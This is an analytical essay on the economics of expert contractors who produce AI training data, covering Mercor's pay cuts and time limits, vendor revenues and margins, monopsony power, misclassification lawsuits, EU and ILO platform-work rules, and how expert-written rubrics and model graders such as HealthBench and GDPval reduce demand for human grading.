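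Time limits can reduce real pay even when the rate stays the same. Chris was afraid of losing his place, so he turned Insightful off while he read instructions, and worked unpaid whenever he went over the limit. Suppose someone on $60 an hour has three and a half hours for a task that takes five. If they record only the permitted time, they earn $210, or $42 for each hour worked. The limit will also look reasonable because the recorded time is within it, which gives managers a reason to keep it.

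Some of the disruption starts with the developers. When a model is weak at chemistry, the developer orders a batch of chemistry data, then waits to see whether training on it helps. Meanwhile, the chemists have no work. The developer may then want a slightly different task that takes longer than the vendor allowed for in its price. The vendor then has to accept a smaller margin, pay workers less or make them work faster. A senior employee at a major vendor told Dzieza that vendors often get little warning.

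Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, replied that this is project work, which can "extend, pause, or end at any time" as customers' needs change. She said that many complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job. This is a fair answer to complaints about pauses, which Mercor clearly warns about in its rules, but not to the complaint about time limits. A person can accept temporary work and still object to doing five hours' work for three and a half hours' pay.

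### Why stumpers get harder to write

A question that stumps the model takes longer to write as the model improves, even if the expert works as well as before. If the model fails on a share *p* of the questions an expert tries, the expert needs an average of 1/*p* attempts to find one it fails. If each attempt takes *a* minutes and the answer and rubric take *w* minutes to write, a finished task takes an average of *a*/*p* + *w* minutes.

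The table uses hypothetical figures of 30 minutes for each attempt, two hours for the answer and rubric, and a fixed payment of $240.

| Share of questions the model fails | Attempts needed | Hours per finished task | Earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3 | $80 |
| 25% | 4 | 4 | $60 |
| 10% | 10 | 7 | $34 |
| 5% | 20 | 12 | $20 |

A contractor paid by the hour has the same problem if the time limit stays at three hours, because the extra attempts are unpaid. Raising the limit would protect the contractor, but at $80 an hour the last task would cost $960 in wages, four times as much as the first. The calculation treats every attempt as equally likely to succeed. Experts learn where a model is weak, which helps them for a while, but developers then use the experts' examples to remove the weakness.

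A linguist in Dzieza's investigation had steady rubric work for a year until, late in 2025, the model began finding the right papers for whatever obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about. He had been submitting three or four rubrics a week and now could finish one at best. At a fixed price per rubric, his income would have fallen by about 70%. Colleagues had the same trouble, the project closed, and five months later he still had no work. The openings he saw were for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers.

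A developer could respond by paying much more to the few linguists who can still defeat the model. That may partly explain rates like $400 an hour, and it would lead towards a narrow elite. In the linguist's case, demand moved to other professions instead. If that is usual, total employment could hold up for years while each profession is in demand only briefly. Foody (2025), in *Unlocking human potential in the AI economy*, presents this as progress, with people teaching an agent a task once and then moving on to work it can't yet do. The linguist's five months without work suggest that moving on can be hard, since a doctorate in one subject doesn't qualify anyone to judge work in another.

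Stumpers are only one kind of task, though. Building an imaginary company doesn't take longer as models improve, and an expert can check a better model's answers about as quickly as before, unless the mistakes become harder to spot.

### One project, two pay rates

In 2025 Mercor also ran a large generalist project called Musen. On 12 November, Forbes (2025) broke the story of its cancellation after speaking to five of its contractors. Workers on the project reviewed video and audio from Facebook and Instagram's short-video service, Reels, to train AI to identify people and products. They were told the customer was Meta, although Mercor never officially named it. The work paid $21 an hour, and the project's Slack group at one point included more than 5,000 people.

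In October, managers said the work would last at least until December, but Mercor cancelled it in early November and contractors lost access to Slack. Within hours, the company offered them places on a new project, Nova. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, which credits Forbes with the first report, adds that Nova paid $16 an hour. A contractor who had worked on both projects said the tasks were the same.

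Mercor's email to contractors promised steadier work and higher limits on hours. That could help someone who had been short of tasks, but pay for the same job fell 24%, from $21 to $16 an hour, so a person has to work 31% longer to earn the same amount. Mercor told Business Insider that the publication's information was "inaccurate", without saying what was wrong, and that it always makes clear the work is temporary, but neither statement explains the pay cut.

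Dzieza later reported that the thousands who moved to Nova had no team leads, and that Mercor had removed the support channels and private messages from Slack. The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. One supervisor wrote that Mercor wouldn't actively hire in those states, but that people already on the project could continue. Minimum-wage law doesn't protect independent contractors, and several lawsuits dispute whether Mercor's workers are independent.

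Nova paid $16 an hour, the same as the starting rate for GlobalLogic's generalists, and Musen had effectively been a crowd project. Mercor, which advertises $80 an hour for a geophysicist, was therefore running both tiers of a split market, with the same AI interview and time-tracking software.

The two tiers also shared some workers. Lindsay, a graphic designer in her fifties, began at Mercor by producing design data and then took Musen because she needed the money. Katya, who had been writing rubrics, turned down an invitation to Nova. Both were offered work in the lower tier, and there is little evidence of people moving up from video tagging to expert work, as they would on a career ladder.

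### How many full-time jobs?

In July 2026 Mercor reported paying more than $4 million a day to 30,000 contractors, or about $133 each. At its stated average of $86 an hour, that is about 46,500 hours of work a day, or 326,000 a week, equivalent to some 8,100 people working 40 hours a week. The result is approximate because the payroll and the hourly rate come from different dates.

Business Insider reported an earlier payroll figure, which shows how little the headcount reveals.

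| Date | Contractors | Daily pay | Pay per contractor per day | Full-time jobs at $86 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Over 30,000 | Over $1.5 million | $50 | 3,100 |
| July 2026 | 30,000 | Over $4 million | $133 | 8,100 |

Mercor's reported number of contractors hardly changed, while daily pay grew by about 170%. Contractors may have worked more hours or earned higher rates, or Mercor may have kept quoting an old headcount.

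The $86 average is the weakest part of the calculation, and it looks too high given the figures for Musen. At that rate, the October payroll would have bought about 122,000 hours a week. If Musen's 5,000 contractors had each worked 20 hours a week, they would have used 100,000 of those hours. That would leave 22,000 hours for the other 25,000 people, whose pay would have to average about $380 an hour, which isn't credible.

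Musen may have offered far fewer hours, since it was often paused. More probably, Mercor's average weights each contract or person equally, so a lawyer who works two hours counts as much as a video tagger who works 30. If the true average for an hour of work in July was $50, the payroll would pay for 14,000 full-time jobs. Unrecorded work like Chris's would raise the number further.

Even 14,000 people is well short of a mass occupation, but the total pay is substantial. At $4 million a day, Mercor would take 150 days to pay out the $600 million that Outlier says it has paid its contributors in total, though Outlier claims 30 times as many people.

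### Laid-off writers and moonlighting doctors

At $86 an hour, Mercor's average contractor works about 11 paid hours a week. Some contractors do this work on the side, and others depend on it for a living. Those hours would suit a doctor who does a few cases in the evening, but they are too few for most people who depend on the work.

Many of the people Dzieza interviewed had lost their previous work, some directly to AI. Chris used to draft episodes for a reality show until its producers began using ChatGPT. Lindsay lost 85% of her design work in a year and blames image generators. Futurism cites Wall Street Journal interviews with two other Mercor workers. One is an automotive journalist who was laid off in 2024, and the other is a video editor who joked to friends about training AI to take her job.

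Other contractors already have a profession that pays. Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’*, drawing on a Bloomberg report, describes doctors, lawyers, bankers and journalists who train AI on the side. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) adds underemployed creative workers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, who fall somewhere between these extremes. Graduates have had particular trouble finding ordinary jobs. Handshake, an early-career recruitment site, reported in August 2025 that job adverts had fallen by more than 16% in a year while applications per advert had risen by 26%. Handshake has since begun recruiting data workers itself.

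A practising doctor loses some extra income when a project is cancelled, while Katya lost a flat. Whether people have other work also affects what Mercor has to pay them. A civil rights attorney with clients won't give up an evening for $45, but an experienced copywriter without clients might. Chris knows award-winning producers and directors who rely on this work to buy food. Their skills are rare, but they have fewer well-paid alternatives than before. As with the labellers in Nairobi, pay depends partly on what a person could earn elsewhere, and AI can reduce that by taking over their old job.

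Some contractors do well. One playwright was making $10,000 a month, and a chemist kept finding work by demonstrating poker and singing as well as chemistry. About 80% of Mercor's contractors live in the United States, according to Fortune, so offshoring isn't the main reason the company has a lower tier.

Mercor doesn't publish how many of its contractors have another job, but it has data that would help answer the question. It asks contractors every week how many hours they are available, even when their project is paused, and Insightful records how many they work. If most people offer about ten hours and work ten, Mercor is mainly buying professionals' spare time. If most offer 40 and work ten, Mercor has a large pool of underemployed people waiting for the next task.

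## The few buyers, the data vendors and the contractors' bargaining power

A contractor who dislikes Mercor's terms can apply to Surge AI, Handshake, micro1 or several other data vendors. But these companies sell mostly to the same few AI developers, so a contractor who switches vendors may still work for the same customer. Contractors' bargaining power therefore depends on how many developers buy data as well as how many vendors are hiring.

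### What the vendors take in and what they keep

Vendors usually report gross revenue, which is everything customers pay, including what the vendors pass on to contractors. They also often quote annualised revenue, which is typically a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, this can be far more than it has ever earned in a year.

The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* cites financial documents that put Mercor's gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. *Mercor*, a profile by Sacra, which estimates private companies' finances, puts annualised revenue at $2 billion in June. Both figures can be right if revenue grew during the half-year, because Mercor averaged $102 million a month over that period and $2 billion a year is $167 million a month.

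Several rivals have grown just as quickly. micro1 went from an annualised $125 million at the end of 2025 to $1 billion in October 2026, according to Sacra's *micro1*. Handshake's AI-training business grew from at most $10 million to nearly $1 billion in about a year, according to Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. Asplund's *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers* estimates it at about $950 million. Snorkel AI, which used to sell software that helped developers make their own training data, now sells data made with the help of tens of thousands of experts. This business grew more than 18-fold in almost a year, according to Deutscher's *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* (2026).

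Scale AI's revenue has grown slowly by comparison, from $870 million in 2024 to just under $1 billion in 2025, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). Scale AI (2026) also mentions more than $1 billion in "new business", which probably counts signed contracts rather than revenue. Surge's revenue is the hardest to measure because the company is private and publishes no accounts. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported annual revenue above $1 billion, and Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, gives $1.4 billion for 2025.

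| Vendor | Revenue | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $3 billion | Annualised gross, October 2026, estimate |
| Surge AI | $1.4 billion | Whole of 2025, unconfirmed |
| micro1 | $1 billion | Annualised, October 2026, estimate |
| Scale AI | Just under $1 billion | Whole of 2025, including AI applications |
| Handshake | About $950 million | Annualised gross from AI training, April 2026, estimate |
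| Snorkel AI | $375 million | Annualised, September 2026, company figure |
| Turing | About $300 million | Annualised, 2024, company figure |

The figures differ too much in date and definition to rank the companies precisely, and Turing's is too old to be a good guide to its present size. Mercor is probably the largest, though, unless Surge has more than doubled its revenue in 2026.

Mercor's contractors receive about two-thirds of its revenue, according to Qiezi (2026), *The AI "Data Factory" Behind OpenAI and Anthropic*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Handshake seems to split its revenue similarly. Asplund estimates that Handshake kept $450 million of its $1.1 billion total revenue after paying contractors, which implies payouts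 of $650 million. If the AI business made all of these payouts, contractors received 68% of that business's revenue.

These shares are far higher than the 11% that a junior labeller at Sama took home of the hourly rate OpenAI paid. The real gap is somewhat smaller, because Mercor's contractors still have to pay tax and provide their own workplace. Even so, expert contractors seem to get a much larger part of what the customer pays.

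At October's rate, a one-third margin would leave Mercor with about $1 billion a year to pay for its staff, computing and offices. Investors are betting on much more. Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* on 10 November 2026 that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of a year earlier. The round included a tender in which employees could sell shares.

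Mercor expects its margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030, according to Qiezi. If contractor pay remains nearly all of its direct cost, contractors will go from receiving $67 of every $100 that customers spend to $54 and then $44. Hourly pay wouldn't necessarily fall, because a vendor can sell the same training environment to several customers. Each extra sale raises the margin, but contractors paid by the hour or the task don't share in it. The margin could also rise because Mercor pays people less for the same work, as it did when it moved contractors from Musen to Nova. The forecast doesn't separate the two.

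### A dozen important customers

About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that make AI models, The Information reported. Its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and newer developers such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Surge's growth came mainly from about 12 leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Sacra's *Surge AI*. Meta, which owns part of Scale, has committed to buying from it until 2030. Simplify's *Scale AI*, a profile for job-seekers, cites a Forbes estimate that this commitment equals nearly half of Scale's annual sales.

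A vendor can suddenly lose one of these customers after a security breach. In March 2026 attackers reached Mercor's systems through LiteLLM, widely used software for connecting programs to AI models, and claimed to have taken four terabytes of data. Meta suspended all its work with Mercor while it investigated, and had not resumed it by late July. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) describes Meta as a customer Mercor lost because of the breach.

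Mercor's revenue still more than doubled between the end of 2025 and June, so other developers must have increased their spending by far more than Meta withdrew. That growth protects the vendor better than it protects contractors, because someone who tagged videos for Meta can't move to a new OpenAI project that needs tax lawyers.

In *Venture's AI Fever Goes Nuclear*, Hornstein points to the risk that a large developer will switch from Mercor to a rival. Even a credible threat to switch gives the developer leverage over price, and a vendor that accepts a lower price has less money to pay contractors. Having to wait for a new vendor to recruit and train people makes switching harder, but a developer that already uses several vendors can send the next batch of work to another one.

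Mercor is trying to find other customers. Qiezi reports that it has told investors that start-ups and large companies outside AI will bring in more revenue than model developers by 2028, and that developers will account for less than a third of revenue by 2030. These are forecasts from fundraising material, but Mercor's customers already include Citi and the finance company Ramp. Scale is making a similar shift. Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) interprets its choice of chief executive as a sign that it sees itself as a supplier of AI to businesses rather than a data company.

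If ordinary companies become large buyers, experts will depend less on the decisions of a few laboratories. A hospital testing its own AI system would still need doctors even after OpenAI had enough medical data. But it might well use its own doctors, in which case the vendor's contractors would gain nothing.

### How one buyer can hold down pay

Monopsony power is a buyer's ability to hold pay down because workers have few other buyers for their work. A vendor can have some of this power even with a dozen rivals if workers are slow to switch between them.

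Suppose a vendor employs 100 physicists at $80 an hour and would have to offer $81 to attract one more. If everyone gets the same rate, an hour of the newcomer's time costs the vendor $181, which is the newcomer's $81 plus an extra dollar for each of the other 100. The vendor will hire the newcomer only if that hour brings in at least $181, so it would turn down a physicist whose work brings in $150 an hour, even though that is nearly twice the pay.

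How much this matters depends on the elasticity of labour supply to the employer, written ε. It is the percentage by which the labour on offer rises when that employer raises pay by 1%. An employer that maximises profit hires until the last hour brings in exactly what it costs:

MRP = w × (1 + 1/ε), and therefore w = MRP × ε / (1 + ε)

Here w is hourly pay, and MRP, the marginal revenue product, is what the last hour of work adds to revenue after other costs. In the example, a 1.25% rise in pay attracts 1% more physicists, so ε is 0.8 and pay is 44% of MRP.

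| Elasticity ε | Pay as a share of what the last hour brings in |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.8 | 44% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 91% |

Mercor pays out two-thirds of its revenue, but it has other costs for each hour it sells, such as checking the work, so pay must be more than two-thirds of what is left after those costs. That share is exactly two-thirds in the row for an elasticity of 2, so Mercor's figures point to a higher elasticity if the last hour sells for about the average price. A company trying to gain market share quickly may also pay more than the formula predicts.

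The two-thirds share doesn't measure the developers' power over vendors, either. If OpenAI pushed Mercor's price down from $120 an hour to $90 and Mercor still paid out two-thirds, contractors' pay would fall from $80 an hour to $60 while their share stayed the same.

The formula also assumes that the vendor pays everyone the same rate. A vendor that could offer each candidate the lowest pay they would accept wouldn't have to give the other 100 physicists a raise to hire the newcomer. It would hire more people, but they would keep less of the value of their work. Mercor sets pay separately for each engagement, so it can do this more easily than an employer with a public pay scale, though the rates in its adverts limit how much it can vary pay.

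### From Mechanical Turk to lawyers and doctors

The best-known estimate for online work comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where customers called requesters post small tasks for anyone to take. The market ought to be competitive, since workers can choose among many requesters and leave one with a click. Dube, Jacobs, Naidu and Suri (2020) tested this in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*. They collected a large set of task listings, used machine learning to compare tasks that differed only in pay, and measured how much faster workers took the better-paid ones. They also reanalysed five experiments in which researchers had set pay at random.

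Both methods gave an elasticity of around 0.1, so a requester who raised pay by 10% would attract only about 1% more work. By the formula, a requester who made full use of this power over pay would pay about 9% of what the work was worth. The experiments set pay at random, so hidden differences between tasks can't explain the low elasticity. The 9% is less certain than the elasticity, because many requesters are academics or small businesses that probably pick a round number without working out the lowest they could pay.

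Elasticity is likely to be higher among professionals. On Mechanical Turk, the pay for two tasks may differ by a few cents, which isn't worth ten minutes of searching, while an extra $20 an hour over several weeks is easily worth an evening of applications. Doctors and lawyers can also compare an offer with their normal hourly income, and can still pay the rent if they turn it down.

Other features of expert work make it harder for contractors to switch vendors. Each switch means another round of largely unpaid checks and training. Confidentiality agreements can prevent contractors from showing a new vendor their previous work. Advertised rates are a poor guide to real earnings, so applicants can't easily tell which vendor pays better. And there may be only one or two projects in a given speciality at any time, however many vendors there are.

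Pay can be low even when vendors have little monopsony power. If a laid-off copywriter earning $45 an hour from one vendor would leave immediately for another that offers $50, the first vendor has little monopsony power, and pay is low because there are many copywriters and not much work. More demand for copywriting would then help the copywriter more than added competition among vendors.

Mercor could estimate its own labor supply elasticity from the change that cut pay for the same video tagging from $21 to $16 an hour. If it offered 5,000 people places on Nova and 4,000 accepted, the elasticity would be ln(0.8) / ln(16/21), or about 0.8. If 4,870 accepted, it would be about 0.1, as on Mechanical Turk. Either number would probably be too low for normal times, because these people had just lost their project and had no time to look for other work. Mercor could get a cleaner estimate by offering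 otherwise identical contracts at randomly chosen rates and recording who accepted and who stayed.

### The case that competition raises pay

The adverts offering civil rights lawyers $400 suggest that vendors are competing hard for some experts. Handshake's growth shows how quickly a newcomer can enter the market if it already has access to the right people, as Handshake did through its network of 18 million students and graduates. If Mercor underpaid physicists badly enough, Handshake or micro1 could offer them more and still make a profit. On this view, contractors get two-thirds of the revenue because vendors that offered much less would lose them.

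This argument is persuasive when applied to people with scarce qualifications and other work. It is weaker for everyone else, because vendors also compete for customers by promising lower prices. A vendor bidding for a large video-tagging contract can reasonably assume that it will fill the jobs at $16 an hour. Foody writes that Mercor has more than five million experts in its network, while Sacra puts the number active in a week at just over 30,000. Even if most of the five million have lost interest, the vendor can choose from many applicants for an ordinary project.

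Mercor's margin rose while its rivals were growing very fast. If competition for contractors had been the main influence, the margin should have tended to fall. The increase suggests that rivals haven't yet forced Mercor to pay contractors a larger share of its revenue. It doesn't prove that Mercor gained power over them, because better software or a shift towards more profitable products might explain the increase.

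Developers can buy records of office work instead of an expert's time. Sacra argues that banks and law firms are unlikely to share internal data with AI developers that might automate their business, which makes their former employees a valuable source of the same knowledge. But some companies are evidently willing to sell. Constantin (2026), in *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*, reports that micro1 will spend $1 billion on company data in 12 months, as much as its annualised revenue. Ooak, a French start-up that licenses corporate data and builds simulated offices, has passed $100 million in annualised revenue, according to Shao (2026), in *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*.

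Payment for such data goes to the company that owns it. An accountant whose old emails and spreadsheets help train a model may get nothing, and may also find less demand for rubrics written by freelancers. The data can also create some expert work, since someone has to turn the records into tasks and decide what a good result looks like. But the more knowledge the records already contain, the fewer hours of expert time the developer needs to buy.

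### Lawsuits over status, unpaid time and stolen data

Contractors who can't negotiate better terms can try to win them in court. Steve McKinney, who had worked for Outlier, sued Scale in San Francisco in December 2024. He alleged the company had wrongly classed its workers as independent contractors and underpaid them. Another former worker made similar claims in January 2025, and a federal suit that month alleged psychological harm from disturbing material. The US Department of Labor also investigated Scale's compliance with wage law, but dropped the inquiry in May 2025.

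Surge faced a similar suit the same month over DataAnnotation, the website it uses to recruit many of its workers. The plaintiff alleged misclassification and unpaid training. Handshake also relies on contractors, so a ruling against a competitor could affect its costs.

California law makes this a serious risk for vendors. The state's courts generally presume that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that it doesn't control how the person works, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the person has an independent business of the same kind. Mercor would have trouble proving the second, because people who write rubrics are making what it sells. It could reply that it runs a marketplace and that the experts serve its customers, but its screenshots and time limits would still be evidence that it controls how they work.

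The outcome would matter most to the lower tier, because a minimum wage protects someone tagging videos for $16 an hour with unpaid waiting time but does little for a geophysicist on $80. California also exempts practising lawyers, accountants and some other licensed professionals from this test and applies an older one that is easier for companies to meet. It is debatable whether a lawyer who marks a chatbot's answers is practising law for this purpose.

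Employee status could also have disadvantages for contractors. A vendor that had to pay for waiting and training would probably recruit fewer people and give each of them more hours. That would suit someone like Katya if she were chosen, but a doctor who wants to work four hours on a Sunday might no longer find work.

Five contractors sued over the breach at Mercor, alleging that it had exposed their personal data, according to Sacra. Contractors have an unusual amount to lose in such a breach because vendors ask for identity documents and video interviews before offering any work. Sacra also reports that another vendor, Scale, brought a case accusing Mercor of misusing confidential documents about its customers. Scale has since dropped the case and can't bring it again.

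### New rules in Europe and at the International Labour Organization

European Union countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. The directive covers companies that organise paid work by individuals at a customer's request, at least partly online, and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. It applies to work done in the EU wherever the company is based, and to online tasks as well as deliveries and taxi rides.

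Outlier fits this description well, and Mercor probably does too. If the facts point to direction and control, the law must presume that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Each country uses its own definition of employment, so the same rater could be an employee in Spain and self-employed in Poland.

Some of the protections also apply to genuinely self-employed people. Platforms may not collect data about them while they are not working. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the worker can ask for a review. Platforms must also provide a private way for workers to contact each other and give written reasons for withholding payment. A worker in Kenya whose Remotasks account closed the day before payday had no comparable rights. In Europe, Mercor would probably have had to offer a substitute when it removed private messages from its Slack.

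The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, aims for much wider coverage with its 2026 standard on platform work. In June 2025 its members decided that the standard should be a convention, with a recommendation to guide countries in applying it. The draft covered online and local work, and both employees and the self-employed. But an ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and the United States has ratified very few.

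| Worker | EU directive | ILO convention |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier rater in Portugal | Covered | If Portugal ratifies |
| Mercor contractor in California | Not covered | If the United States ratifies, which is unlikely |
| Remotasks freelancer in the Philippines | Not covered | If the Philippines ratifies |
| Labeller on the payroll of an office vendor in Nairobi | Not covered | Probably not, as the employer isn't a platform |

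The convention would make the biggest difference in countries like the Philippines, where officials weren't sure how to regulate Remotasks. These countries may hesitate to ratify it before their neighbours do, because platforms can leave easily, as Remotasks did in Kenya with just an email.

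## Professionals who write grading criteria for AI graders

Bargaining power and employment law affect a contractor's hourly pay, but the number of hours a developer needs to buy depends on how many outputs each hour of work helps grade. A rater who compares two outputs has judged only those two, whereas a model grader can use an expert's rubric to score thousands without further human input.

### How a rubric becomes a score

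The model grader decides whether a reply meets each criterion, and the score is a fraction:

score = points for all criteria met, including negative ones / total of the positive points

Suppose a doctor writes a rubric for the question about taking ibuprofen with a blood-pressure drug, and the chatbot gives two replies.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination can raise blood pressure | 5 | Met | Met |
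| Mentions strain on the kidneys | 2 | Met | Met |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist | 3 | Met | Not met |
| Tells the user to stop the prescribed drug | −3 | Met | Not met |
| Score | | (5 + 2 + 3 − 3) / 10 = 70% | (5 + 2) / 10 = 70% |

The replies get the same score, although only A could put someone in hospital. If the doctor raises the penalty from 3 points to 8, A's score falls to 20%. Choosing the penalty takes medical judgement, but the doctor only has to do it once, and the grader then applies it to every reply.

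### OpenAI's HealthBench

The best-known set of rubrics written by professionals is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test chatbots on medical conversations. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, an average of about 185 criteria and 19 conversations per physician. Software generated most of the conversations, so much of the physicians' effort went into deciding what a good reply would contain.

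OpenAI used its GPT-4.1 model as the grader. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) repeated OpenAI's check of the grader on 3,000 examples that doctors had also graded. It measured agreement with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising criteria that a reply meets and criteria that it doesn't. The grader scored 0.707 against doctors, and doctors scored 0.681 against each other. The model therefore agreed with doctors about as well as another doctor did, but neither figure is high. Doctors often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion, even one that another doctor has written down.

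Agnoli and colleagues then applied the 262 physicians' rubrics to answers the physicians had never seen. They put HealthBench questions to Google and had GPT-4.1 grade 3,474 AI Overviews, the search summaries that GlobalLogic's super raters used to check by hand. A doctor spending a minute on each of the 41,180 verdicts would have needed 686 hours, but the researchers hired no doctors and had no clinical expertise themselves. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. Where a rubric listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to check for, 22.2% of the overviews made it.

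OpenAI also tested whether doctors could improve its models' answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors who edited answers from September 2024 models made them better, while doctors who wrote without AI scored lowest. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 were outscoring doctors without anyone editing the models' answers. The comparison is a little unfair to doctors, who don't normally answer patients in long chat messages. Still, it gave developers less reason to pay doctors to edit answers, though developers still needed people to decide what a good answer was.

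The 2026 successor required much more expert attention per question. *HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) used physicians' conversations with ChatGPT, about a third of which were deliberate attempts to make it fail. At least three physicians worked on each rubric. The researchers kept only 525 of 15,079 candidate cases, favouring those that OpenAI's recent models handled badly. OpenMFM's summary for clinicians, also titled *HealthBench Professional* (2026), counts 190 physicians, or fewer than three finished cases per physician.

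For comparison, OpenAI had specialists in the relevant field answer every case, with unlimited time and access to the web but no AI. A version of ChatGPT for clinicians, running on GPT-5.4, scored 51.0 to their 42.7 on questions about patient care and 64.1 to their 32.1 on writing and documentation. The two were level on the difficult cases from ordinary use.

### GDPval and its human graders

OpenAI relied much more on human graders for GDPval, its test of professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. These are the occupations with the highest total wages in each sector, among those where at least 60% of the work is digital.

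The professionals recruited for the project needed at least four years' experience and a record of promotion and recognition, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, some training and a quiz. On average, they had 14 years' experience. They turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Every task went through at least three human reviews.

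For 220 of these tasks, other people from the same occupation ranked unlabelled work by models and by the original professional. The blinding was imperfect because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

This method takes a lot of skilled time. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and OpenAI collected nine per task, or 1,980 for each model. If each took one hour, testing a single model would take one professional almost a full working year, although graders could save time by ranking several pieces of work together.

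OpenAI therefore trained a model to make the same comparisons. It agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Without ties, random choices would agree half the time, so the automated grader achieved about three-quarters of the experts' agreement above chance. The grader is useful for quick tests during development, but OpenAI still recommends human graders. The experts also judged structure, style and relevance, which are harder to reduce to a list than the facts in a medical answer.

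Newer tests cover different professions. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value AI produces per unit of energy, introduces GDPWorks, a set of 83 tasks with rubrics made by the data vendor Snorkel AI. GDPWorks adds 36 occupations, from purchasing managers to bioinformatics scientists. Its median task would take an expert an estimated four hours, compared with 2.34 hours in GDPval.

The research firm SemiAnalysis took the opposite approach with GDPx, released in November 2026. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue against choosing fields by their share of GDP, because many tasks aren't valuable enough to justify the price of the strongest models. GDPx has 206 tasks from 14 specialised data partners in fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. The top score was 12% at launch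 and 19.3% by the end of the month. If developers choose their training data the same way, they will hire chip designers and traders, but few of the property managers or civil servants a broad test would need.

### When a rubric pays for itself

Suppose a rubric costs $300 of expert time, a human comparison costs $1 and a model grade costs one cent. The two methods cost the same when

n × $1 = $300 + n × $0.01, so n = 300 / 0.99, or about 303 outputs

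| Outputs judged | Human comparisons | Rubric and model grader |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100 | $301 |
| 303 | $303 | $303.03 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $310 |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $400 |

All the outputs have to answer the same question, because the rubric fits only that question. Reinforcement learning easily produces enough outputs. A model that attempts a question 16 times in each round of training passes 303 attempts in the nineteenth round.

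If a generalist rater earns $15 an hour, a $1 comparison pays for four minutes of work, and 10,000 comparisons take 667 hours. The rubric replaces that work with three hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour. This saves the developer $9,600, and it would still save money at any expert rate below $3,300 an hour. Nobody will pay that much while other qualified people would write the rubric for $100 an hour, but the savings explain why a developer can offer a specialist several hundred dollars an hour while cutting raters who earn $16.

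The case for a rubric is even stronger for professional work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that an expert's review of one model's output in GDPval took 109 minutes and cost $86, based on median wages that probably understate what experts this experienced charge. At that price, a $300 rubric pays for itself on the fourth output and a $3,000 rubric on the thirty-fifth. Professionals who only mark answers are therefore easier to replace than generalists, if someone can write down what they look for.

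The 667 hours are an upper limit on the work lost. Few developers would have bought 10,000 human judgements on one question, so many model grades replace no human work, and cheaper AI may lead developers to train on far more questions. Rubrics also stop being useful once nearly every reply gets full marks, because the developer then learns nothing from the score and has to buy a harder question.

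### Who writes the rubric

A developer could save most of the $300 by having a model write the rubric too, but for now this lowers the quality. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, cites a test in which model graders were about 27% more accurate with expert-written criteria than with model-written ones.

A cheaper compromise is to have doctors correct a model's draft rubrics and then reuse the corrections. *ClinAlign* (2026) extracted general principles from physicians' edits and had a model turn the relevant ones into criteria for each question. It then trained models using each kind of rubric and tested them on HealthBench. Unedited drafts raised one of the two reported scores from 40.6 to 46.9, doctor-revised rubrics raised it to 51.0, and rubrics built from the principles raised it to 51.1.

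The doctors' contribution added about four points, and most of that gain remained when no doctor looked at the individual question. If that holds in other fields, developers will need professionals mainly when they enter a new subject or when professional practice changes. That points to a narrow elite with less steady work than you would expect from the number of rubrics.

### Where rubrics go wrong

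Any rubric can leave out something important, and expert-written questions sometimes contain outright errors. Even a rubric with correct criteria can mislead, because most rubrics just add up points. *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that raters interpret vague criteria differently or fall back on a general impression.

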